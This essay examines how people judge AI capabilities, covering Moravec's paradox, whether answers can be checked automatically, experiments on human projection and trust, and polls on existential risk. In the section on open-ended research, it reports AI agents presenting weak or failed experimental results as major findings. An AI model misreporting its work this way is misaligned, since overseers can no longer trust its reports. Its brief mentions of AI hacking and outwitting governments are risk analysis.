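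The second conclusion is sometimes correct. Deep Blue could only play chess. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott agreed that it was not intelligent, because it could not pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he disagreed with commentators who thought it showed no intelligence at all because it only searched through possible moves.

People can guard against the AI effect by stating in advance what would change their minds. Hofstadter and the reporter both did this, but each abandoned his test once a machine passed it. Their reasons were respectable, but people can usually find one afterwards. The objection that machines are narrow is also weaker now that a single chatbot can write an essay, repair a program and prove a theorem.

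An AI that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not anyone thinks the task requires intelligence, so the word "intelligence" matters less for judging existential risk than it may seem. Hofstadter and the reporter both wrote about AI for a living, so it is unclear how common the AI effect is among people like Dana.

### Essays before laundry

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks that controlling one's muscles is harder than using language, and that using language is harder than chess. Most people would rank them the other way around, which he calls naive. Machines have mostly acquired these abilities in his order, easiest first. They beat the world chess champion in 1997 and were writing fluent English by the early 2020s. Someone who relied on the common ranking would have expected a machine that could clear a table long before one that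 could write a sonnet.

Household robots have lagged. In January 2026 Narayanan still treated robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers as something people were waiting for. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but they only have to cover a floor. A laundry robot has to find a sock under a bed, turn it the right way out and recognise its pair, and it has to do this in homes that are all different.

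Machines can learn a difficult physical skill such as driving, but slowly. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Narayanan thinks these cars are now much safer than human drivers, but many people are only beginning to notice them.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This claim is now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it with a four-step argument from evolution.

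1. Natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for up to a billion years, so the human brain has excellent machinery for both.
2. This machinery works unconsciously and almost everyone has it, so seeing and walking feel easy.
3. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are still bad at it and have to concentrate, so it feels hard.
4. An engineer who wants a machine to match people has to match whatever evolution has produced. The standard is extremely high for walking and quite low for algebra.

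How hard a task feels depends on how well evolution has prepared people for it, not on how much computation it takes. Moravec thought abstract reasoning was not very difficult in itself and only seemed so because humans were new to it.

People now often use the name "Moravec's paradox" for a broader claim, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and the reverse. Moravec was comparing two particular groups of skills. If the broader claim were true, anyone could predict the future of AI by ranking tasks by human difficulty and reversing the ranking. Human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI, would also be wrong almost every time. Laboratory experiments show that people do make this assumption, but not that they would judge AI better by assuming the opposite.

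### Objections to the paradox

Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a fair sample is for people and for AI, and look for a pattern. He thinks the paradox seems true because AI researchers only discuss the tasks that interest them. Most of the examples in the table are his.

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
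| **Easy for AI** | Judging how bright a picture is; playing tic-tac-toe | Multiplying ten-digit numbers; searching the web |
| **Hard for AI** | Playing football; folding clothes | Predicting hit songs; predicting share prices |

Researchers don't write papers about computers that can play tic-tac-toe, and few serious researchers try to predict hit songs. Football is a popular challenge because people play it every weekend, which shows that it is possible. Web search attracts investment because it saves people so much work. Researchers therefore concentrate on the top-right and bottom-left boxes, the two that fit the paradox.

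If people mostly discuss tasks that fit the paradox, they can see a strong pattern where none exists. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four boxes, so that human difficulty and AI difficulty are uncorrelated. If people discuss all 50 tasks in the two boxes that fit the paradox but only five from each of the other two, the correlation among the 60 tasks they discuss is about −0.67.

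Another objection is that the paradox seems true because of the availability heuristic. People remember a computer that can beat a grandmaster but can't pick up a pawn more easily than one that adds two and two. On this view, we can infer very little about how hard a task is for AI from how hard it is for people, so ordinary intuition and the paradox are both bad rules for judging it.

The famous forecasting failures are also a biased sample, because hardly anyone repeats a forecast that came true. Papert and Simon expected success too early, while Kasparov and Hut expected it too late or never, so people who doubt the risk from AI and people who worry about it can each choose examples that suit their view.

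Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which applied fixed rules to symbols to work out, for example, how to stack blocks in a certain order. They worked in small worlds where the rules covered everything, but failed in ordinary life. Reasoning about a legal dispute or a sick patient takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, because it may depend on everything that animal brains learned earlier.

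He thinks the paradox has done harm in two ways. It has led some people to expect superhuman reasoning at any moment, because reasoning is supposedly easy for machines. It has also led people to ignore the possibility of sudden progress in robotics, because movement is supposedly hard. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until the breakthrough of 2012 or 2013.

### The case for the evolutionary account

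Erdil concedes that Moravec's explanation is incomplete. For example, basic communication is an old skill, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds that evolution will have heavily refined an old skill only if being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving are old skills that meet this condition. He argues that communication was less useful for most of its history because an animal gains little from communicating well with others that communicate badly.

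The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. Erdil puts the information in the human genome at about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less, so genes cannot specify each connection. Evolution could instead improve the brain's general design and its way of learning.

Erdil then compares how much computation people and AI systems use to learn. The brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, and 30 years is about a billion seconds, so a person uses 10^23 to 10^25 calculations by age 30. In 2024 the best AI systems used at least as much computation in training, and far more data. If people were still better at some tasks, their brains must have been using better methods. Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be greatest for the skills that evolution refined most.

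This account also explains why people misjudge difficulty. According to Erdil, people judge how hard something is by how far the best performers surpass everyone else. Walking looks easy because almost everyone can do it, while mathematics looks hard because a great mathematician may achieve ten times as much as an ordinary one. But a skill that evolution has refined for a very long time should vary little between people. Erdil concludes that AI should tend to master a skill sooner when the best person far outperforms a typical person who has trained for equally long.

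In December 2024 Erdil used this account to predict what AI would automate first. He expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music, digital art and much of senior management to be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The paradox as most people repeat it did not lead to predictions with a date attached. His forecasts for mathematics and software have done well, though neither was very daring by the end of 2024. His added condition makes the account harder to refute, because nobody can measure how useful an animal's communication was 50 million years ago, and anyone who wants to explain away an exception can adjust the guess.

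### What AI could do by late 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI succeeding at something considered the height of human thought. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, published that month, about 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) found it in 88 hours. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. A few years earlier, many forecasters had thought AI was unlikely to win gold soon at a mathematics contest for teenagers.

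Test scores show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. So AI has recently succeeded at some tasks in the bottom-left box of the table as well.

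Ordinary office work has proved harder for AI. The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard the group applies to its employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Hong wrote for the group in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%.

In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explained that a model scoring 65% has satisfied 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee, and that Epoch would still reject the work or send it back. The missing points can be the important ones. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the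 models. An employee who did that would not be close to competent, even if the report was well formatted.

The same study found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. But Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The top score was 65% in that round and 82% in one a month later. If the two rounds are comparable, that is fast progress on work thought to be hard for AI.

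Dana could therefore meet a single AI that is better than any mathematician and worse than a junior researcher. She may think the mathematical results are hype if she sees only its office work, or wonder why it hasn't already replaced everyone in her hospital's accounts department if she sees only the mathematics.

### Whether a computer can check the answer

Narayanan and his colleagues think AI's progress on a task is better predicted by whether a computer can automatically check the AI's success than by how hard the task is for humans. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones.

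Automatic checking helps a developer train an AI. The AI attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won. In programming, a computer can run the code to test whether it works. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step of an argument written in a suitable language. As Narayanan points out, an AI cannot improve at law in this way, because nothing can instantly and accurately grade millions of legal arguments.

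Automatic checking also helps after training. If all 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work between them. Most of that work could fail as long as a computer could recognise the proof that succeeded. Ten thousand draft business strategies would be much less useful, because somebody would have to read them and would still not know which was best.

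Kapoor and Narayanan took part in an experiment that tested AI agents on work that cannot be checked automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the AI model, and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

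The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When automated reviewers criticised their work, they mostly added caveats and carried on. A second AI model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

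Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The two models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were no longer the best available by November. The experiment is good evidence of what was difficult for AI that summer, but not of how long it will stay difficult.

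*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a May 2026 experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, when the agent could not find some login details it had stored. The task was long and involved dealing with the outside world, but the goal was clear because the app would either appear in the store or not. This fits the idea that AI has more trouble with vague goals than with long tasks.

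Checkability also explains only part of the pattern. Computer scientists have identified thousands of problems, called NP-complete, for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but probably has no quick way of finding one in every case. Narayanan himself cites them as problems that will probably always be hard for AI. Conversely, AI learned to write fluently by imitating enormous amounts of human writing, even though no program can reliably tell a good essay from a bad one. A task may become easy for AI because a computer can check the answer or because there are plenty of examples to copy. Household chores are harder to learn in either way, because few people have recorded their exact hand movements while folding a shirt, and a robot that learns by trial and error on real crockery will break some of it.

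The checkability and evolutionary accounts both predict that AI will do well at mathematics and software, so its success at both cannot show which account is right. Their predictions differ for management and plumbing. On the evolutionary account, Erdil expected AI to take over much of senior management before plumbing, because people vary so much in how well they manage. Someone who holds the checkability account should instead expect management to be hard for AI, because a company may need years to find out whether a decision was good. They should also be less confident that plumbing will stay hard, because a robot can at least check immediately whether a pipe still leaks.

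The disagreement matters for existential risk because the first step of the argument covers several abilities, and a computer can check some of them more easily than others. It can easily check whether an attempt to break into a computer worked, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Success at outwitting governments over several years is much harder to check. An AI can't practise that a million times, and there are no detailed records of anyone taking over the world for it to copy. The rejected research papers are a reasonable basis for doubting that AI could outwit governments, but they give little reason to doubt that it could help someone attack a power grid.

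## Experiments on how people predict what an AI can do

Dana has no time to read mathematical proofs or rejected research papers, so she judges AI by the chatbot on her phone. It once wrote her an excellent letter to her landlord, and on another day it miscounted the letters in a word. She has to guess what AI can do in general from a handful of experiences like these.

Researchers have studied how people predict what an AI can do, mostly by asking them whether it will answer a particular question correctly. The questions cover topics such as school mathematics, general knowledge and parenting, so the experiments are about everyday use of AI and not beliefs about human survival. They are still relevant because the argument for existential risk starts with a claim about AI's abilities.

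### Judging an AI like a student

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people engage in human projection, which means they take how hard a task is for humans as a guide to how hard it is for AI. A teacher worries more about a pupil who gets 7 + 5 wrong than about one who gets calculus wrong, and people would judge AI in the same way.

In their model, people imagine that a person or an AI has a single level of ability in a subject, and that each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, because a person or AI with high ability would rarely fail it, and passing a hard task is strong evidence of high ability. The designers of standardised school tests make similar assumptions when they estimate a pupil's ability.

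These assumptions work well for pupils. The trouble starts when people use human difficulty to judge an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. Someone with a λ of 0 knows exactly what the AI finds hard. Someone with a λ of 1 assumes that it finds hard whatever people find hard.

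Suppose Dana tries a new AI that she thinks is equally likely to be strong or weak. She believes that a strong AI passes 95% of the tasks that people find easy and 60% of those they find hard, while a weak AI passes 70% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Before she sees it do anything, she puts its chance of passing a hard task at 40%, halfway between 60% and 20%.

She then sees it fail an easy task. A strong AI would fail such a task 5% of the time and a weak one 30%, so the chance that this AI is strong falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or 14%. Her expected success rate on hard tasks falls to 0.14 × 60% + 0.86 × 20%, or 26%. The table compares this with what she would conclude from other results.

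| What Dana sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected success on a hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| It fails an easy task | 14% | 26% |
| It fails a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| It passes an easy task | 58% | 43% |
| It passes a hard task | 75% | 50% |

Dana's arithmetic is right, but her assumptions may be wrong. Suppose a strong AI passes 90% of tasks and a weak one 60%, regardless of how hard people find them. The expected success rate on a hard task is then 75% at the start and 66% after one failure, whether the AI failed an easy task or a hard one. In that case, Dana's estimate of 26% is much too low, because she treated a mistake that would be shocking in a person as equally shocking in an AI.

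### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test whether people think like this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren. They gave the problems to adults and defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong. In August 2023, they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success had no correlation with human difficulty. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, even among those that almost every adult could solve.

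They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Participants tried ten problems themselves and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had solved each one. They earned a little money for accurate predictions.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder, but its actual success rate hardly changed with human difficulty. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' estimates of success were 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT and 6.5 points lower for a person. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

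The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people only partly believe it resembles a person. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the people predicting ChatGPT's performance may instead have thought of it as an unusually good human mathematician. They found a slope of −0.35 among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people's mathematical ability.

In another part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and then revised their estimate. As the model predicts, they became more pessimistic when ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one, and more optimistic when it had solved a hard problem than when it had solved an easy one.

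However, difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success as after a failure, so silly mistakes hurt ChatGPT's reputation less than impressive successes helped it. The researchers estimated that seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that 90% of people fail would raise expectations about 13 points more than seeing it solve one that 10% fail. After a failure, the same difference in difficulty would change expectations by only about 6 points.

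Human projection can therefore also make people overestimate AI. Someone who hears that AI has proved a famous theorem may conclude that it is also good at everything people find easier, such as running an office. That person could end up more worried about AI than the evidence justifies, for the same reason that Dana ended up less worried.

### Choosing between a person and an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people stop projecting once they have watched an AI for a while. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had solved it. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each.

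Participants then had to choose whether people or the AI would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. That plan would average 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving every problem to the AI. Someone who projects completely cannot settle on the best plan, because they reason that if the AI beats people at hard problems, it must have more ability and so must beat them at easy problems too.

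The researchers also varied how human the AI seemed. One group saw "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

More than half of the Morgan group still found the best plan, so most of them were not projecting completely. The groups were also small, with 59 and 58 people. In an earlier, larger sample, the black box also made people less likely to give everything to the AI, but not more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had not realised which problems were hard for humans, and they made this clearer the second time. The evidence that the black box reduces over-use is therefore stronger than the evidence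 that it improves decisions.

If it holds up, companies that give chatbots names and friendly personalities are encouraging the habit that leads customers to misjudge them.

### A parenting chatbot's strange mistakes

Besides projecting human difficulty onto AI, people may assume that an AI which misunderstands a question will do so in a human way. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey chooses from answers that people have already checked, so its usual mistake is to give good advice about something the parent did not ask about.

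Some of these mistakes are stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily give the first.

The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and were the same for everyone. The last two were useless, but one group saw understandable mistakes and the other saw strange ones, which other parents had rated as equally useless. Trust fell 75% more in the group that saw strange mistakes. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of that group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group.

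Over the next three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% of the groups used Dewey, or about six people and 15. These numbers are small, so the link choices are better evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux consider the reaction to strange mistakes misguided because Dewey was usually accurate and did not judge similarity between questions as people do, but parents had no way of knowing this.

The researchers do not claim that projection, or judging what is hard for an AI by what is hard for people, is irrational. Most users know almost nothing about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, but they know a lot about people. Someone who ignored this knowledge and judged each task separately would avoid some errors but would need far more experience to learn what the AI can do. Projection is a good shortcut to the extent that the same tasks are hard for AI and for people.

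### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied a wider range of subjects in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule a person uses to predict an AI's answer to one question after seeing it answer another. If Dana sees a chatbot explain a drug interaction correctly, the function describes how much this changes her confidence that it can calculate a dose, translate a poem or fix her car.

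Participants saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and estimated again for the first one. In total they made 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, has no reason to think differently about its arithmetic. When two questions seemed related, people changed their estimates in fairly consistent ways. Vafa and his colleagues trained a small language model called BERT to predict which pairs would change someone's estimate. Given one pair that did and one that did not, BERT correctly identified the one that did about 81% of the time.

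BERT's predictions also suggest that people change their minds more often after a wrong answer (an average probability of 46%) than after a right one (32%). In one of the paper's examples, seeing an AI correctly answer a basic question about colour does little to convince people that it can do hard chemistry, but seeing it get the colour question wrong makes them doubt its chemistry. Dreyfuss and Raux's model would predict this.

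A more capable AI can make more mistakes in practice if people wrongly generalise from what they have seen it do. For example, two AI systems might both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The simpler one can do nothing else, while the more advanced one can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who tests the simpler system soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who sees the advanced system do multivariable calculus assumes that it can do all mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

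The advanced system also gives twice as many right answers, so it is worse only if wrong answers do serious harm. A student checking homework may be happy with it, but an engineer designing a bridge would be safer with the system whose limits are obvious.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this problem in eight real models. They used BERT to estimate how confident people would be in each model's answers, then compared these estimates with the models' performance. GPT-4 scored highest for users who rely on an answer when they are at least 50% confident in it. It scored lowest for users who require 99% confidence, but its score of 0.379, on a scale from 0 to 1, was close to the best model's 0.392. The invented example shows that a better model can do worse, but this result is weak evidence that it often happens.

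### Trusting an AI too much or too little

People can overestimate an AI and rely on it carelessly, or underestimate it and miss out on its help. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls these errors over-perception and under-perception, and argues that people often underestimate AI most where working with it would help them most. Experiments have found that people make both errors, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task.

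People cannot easily tell when an AI is wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated how reliable the answers were. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they were more confident in the right one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time.

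Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so participants saw more wrong answers than most users would. That may have exaggerated their overconfidence, but it does not explain why they struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants did pay attention when an explanation began with words such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues calculated that people would judge answers more accurately if models used such words whenever their internal confidence was low. How well this would work depends on how accurate that confidence is, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard questions.

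An AI's explanations of its own answers may not help people predict its behavior much either. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how language models would answer follow-up questions, first without seeing the model's explanation of its earlier answer and then with it. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With so few people, a gain in accuracy that small may be due to chance.

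What people hear about an AI before they use it also matters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. A web page described the model accurately, as a better one, or as a worse one. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

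Before they started, people who expected a better model than they were getting rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of people's finished work depended on which model they had used, not on what the page had told them. That quality did not predict how their opinion of the model changed, but whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it did.

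Dana could use an excellent AI for an afternoon and still be unimpressed because someone had told her to expect too much. But the experimental tasks took only a few minutes each, and two of them had no single correct result. She might learn what an AI can do faster if it gave her a wrong drug dose.

There is also evidence that people trust AI too little. Participants in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) judged whether someone was lying after seeing an AI's assessment. Those who thought that they or the average person could detect lies better than the AI tended to depart further from its assessment. The correlations were modest (0.34 and 0.29) and cannot show whether a low opinion of the AI caused people to ignore it.

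People also misjudge how much time AI will save them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI help to save an average of 68.5 seconds on short tasks. They misjudged the savings on both easy and difficult tasks, so the mistake does not seem to come from assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for AI.

People even misjudge whether they will use AI for simple tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people given this task used it. More than 21% used AI to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

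### Which results are out of date

ChatGPT 3.5 is three years old, and its results on school mathematics are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-6 Astra can solve nearly all of a set of research-level problems, so its remaining mistakes on school problems are very unlikely to follow the same pattern as ChatGPT 3.5's. Vafa and colleagues' rankings of GPT-4 and competing models are also out of date, as are the accuracy figures for the models Steyvers and colleagues tested.

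How well human difficulty predicts the performance of newer models depends on the kind of task. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of text task and language. People's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with GPT-5's, where 1 would mean that both sets of scores put the tasks in the same order. Someone who used human difficulty to predict GPT-5's results would have done better than chance but made many mistakes.

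Training methods also affect how closely a model's failures match people's. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) describes a test of how well people and small AI models understood deliberately confusing computer code. Models trained to reason step by step tended to fail where people failed, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. For models without that training, the correlations were close to zero.

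Other studies still find large mismatches between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on the kinds of tasks economists use to make participants work for their pay. The models scored 100% on addition, which people find tiring, but did poorly at counting the zeros in a picture, which people find easy. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reported that leading models, including those trained to reason, failed at counting and simple logic when the problems were long enough.

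The match between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI may also get worse as AI improves. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on questions about everyday cause and effect. People and models had trouble with some of the same questions, but the leading models, which outperformed people, resembled them less closely. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also concludes that human difficulty and AI difficulty diverge as models become more capable. If so, projecting human difficulty onto AI will become less reliable as AI becomes more important.

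The findings about how people predict AI performance may stay true for longer than the findings about what models can do. Participants who predicted how ChatGPT would do on mathematics problems did not know that its errors were unrelated to how hard people find the problems. They applied what they knew about people, and a user in 2026 who tries an unfamiliar model is in much the same position. Companies still design chatbots to converse like people, which seems to encourage users to judge them as they would judge a person.

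Experience might weaken the habit. Dreyfuss and Raux recruited their participants in 2023 and 2024, when many people had barely used a chatbot, and Vafa and colleagues expect the human generalization function to change as people learn more about AI. But Morabito and colleagues found that descriptions of a model influenced frequent chatbot users as much as everyone else. Repeating the experiments every year with current models would show whether people are learning, and whether they are learning as fast as the models change.

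### Does knowing more about AI help?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, used multiple-choice tests to measure how well people understood AI. They found that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it, which is the opposite of what most people expect. For example, among 401 Americans they surveyed online, those with lower scores said they had used AI tools more often in the previous six months.

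Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works. To them, a computer that writes a love poem appears to have feelings, which inspires awe. Someone who knows that the program has learned patterns from millions of texts is less amazed. In line with this, the relationship reversed for tasks that do not seem to require human qualities, and people who knew more about AI were keener to use it for those tasks.

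One of their studies is especially relevant to existential risk. They gave 1,000 people a 17-question test about AI, then asked how capable AI was of seven tasks, such as composing a song and piloting a plane. They also asked how much the participants feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or damage their humanity or their ability to connect with one another.

People who knew less about AI thought it less capable but feared it more. For each extra correct answer on the test, people on average rated AI's capability 0.07 points higher and their fear of it 0.09 points lower, both on seven-point scales. The differences between most people were small, because their test scores were within a few points of one another. But the results contradict the idea that people who think little of AI's abilities will see it as harmless.

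The study does not show that believing AI is incapable causes people to fear it. For instance, people with less education or less secure jobs might know less about AI and also have more to fear from it. The fear score also combined four worries, and only the worry about AI turning against humans is close to existential risk.

Teaching people about AI has had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson helped students manage their use of a chatbot in a science task. But it cites a 2025 experiment in which a short course did not stop people from relying too much on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. A lesson about today's chatbots also might not help people judge what later systems could do.

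### From spelling mistakes to danger

Someone who sees a chatbot misspell a word might conclude that AI could never threaten humanity, much as one poll respondent cited Siri's errors. None of these experiments tested that conclusion. To reach it, a person has to assume that an AI that cannot spell is also bad at dangerous things such as hacking, that future systems will have the same weakness, and that an AI that is bad at such things cannot do great harm.

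Projection makes the assumption about hacking tempting, since people find hacking much harder than spelling. But the evidence for projection comes mostly from predictions within one subject. Vafa and colleagues found that for most pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's predictions about the other, so many people may see no connection between spelling and hacking. The assumption about future systems depends on how fast Dana thinks AI will improve, and the experiments did not measure beliefs about that. A clumsy AI can also be dangerous if someone puts it in charge of a hospital's medicines.

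Researchers could test the inference by randomly dividing people into four groups. One group would see an AI misspell an easy word, another would see the same AI fail a hard problem, a third would see it solve a hard problem, and a fourth would see nothing. Everyone would then estimate the chance that this AI could break into a power company's computers, that an AI could do so in ten years, that people could lose control of such a system, and that AI will cause human extinction this century.

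If people infer from an AI's spelling mistakes that AI is safe, those who saw the misspelling should give lower estimates of risk than everyone else, even for extinction. If they lower only their estimate for this AI, they have learned about one product but haven't changed their view of the danger from AI in general. Their estimates of the chance of losing control might even rise, because an AI that makes silly mistakes can seem unreliable.

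That experiment would show whether people make the inference, but not whether the inference is mistaken. To learn that, researchers would have to compare many AI models and check whether the ones that spell worst are also the worst at hacking. If they are, the misspelled word gives Dana some evidence about what that model can do, but none about how hard the model is to control.

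## What opinion polls measure

Pollsters ask people directly whether AI could end humanity, and most Americans do not dismiss the idea. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not very concerned or not concerned at all.

In another poll, The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Only 27% of them thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), which would put her in the majority. Whether the public discounts the risk therefore depends heavily on what the pollster asks.

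### Seven polls compared

Two other polls came out in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the news. In the Politico poll covered by The Express Tribune, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo News a year earlier, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

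YouGov has also asked about extinction without making AI the main subject. In August 2025, it let people choose up to three threats from a list as the most likely causes of human extinction (YouGov, 2025). In early 2026, it asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, without specifying which.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
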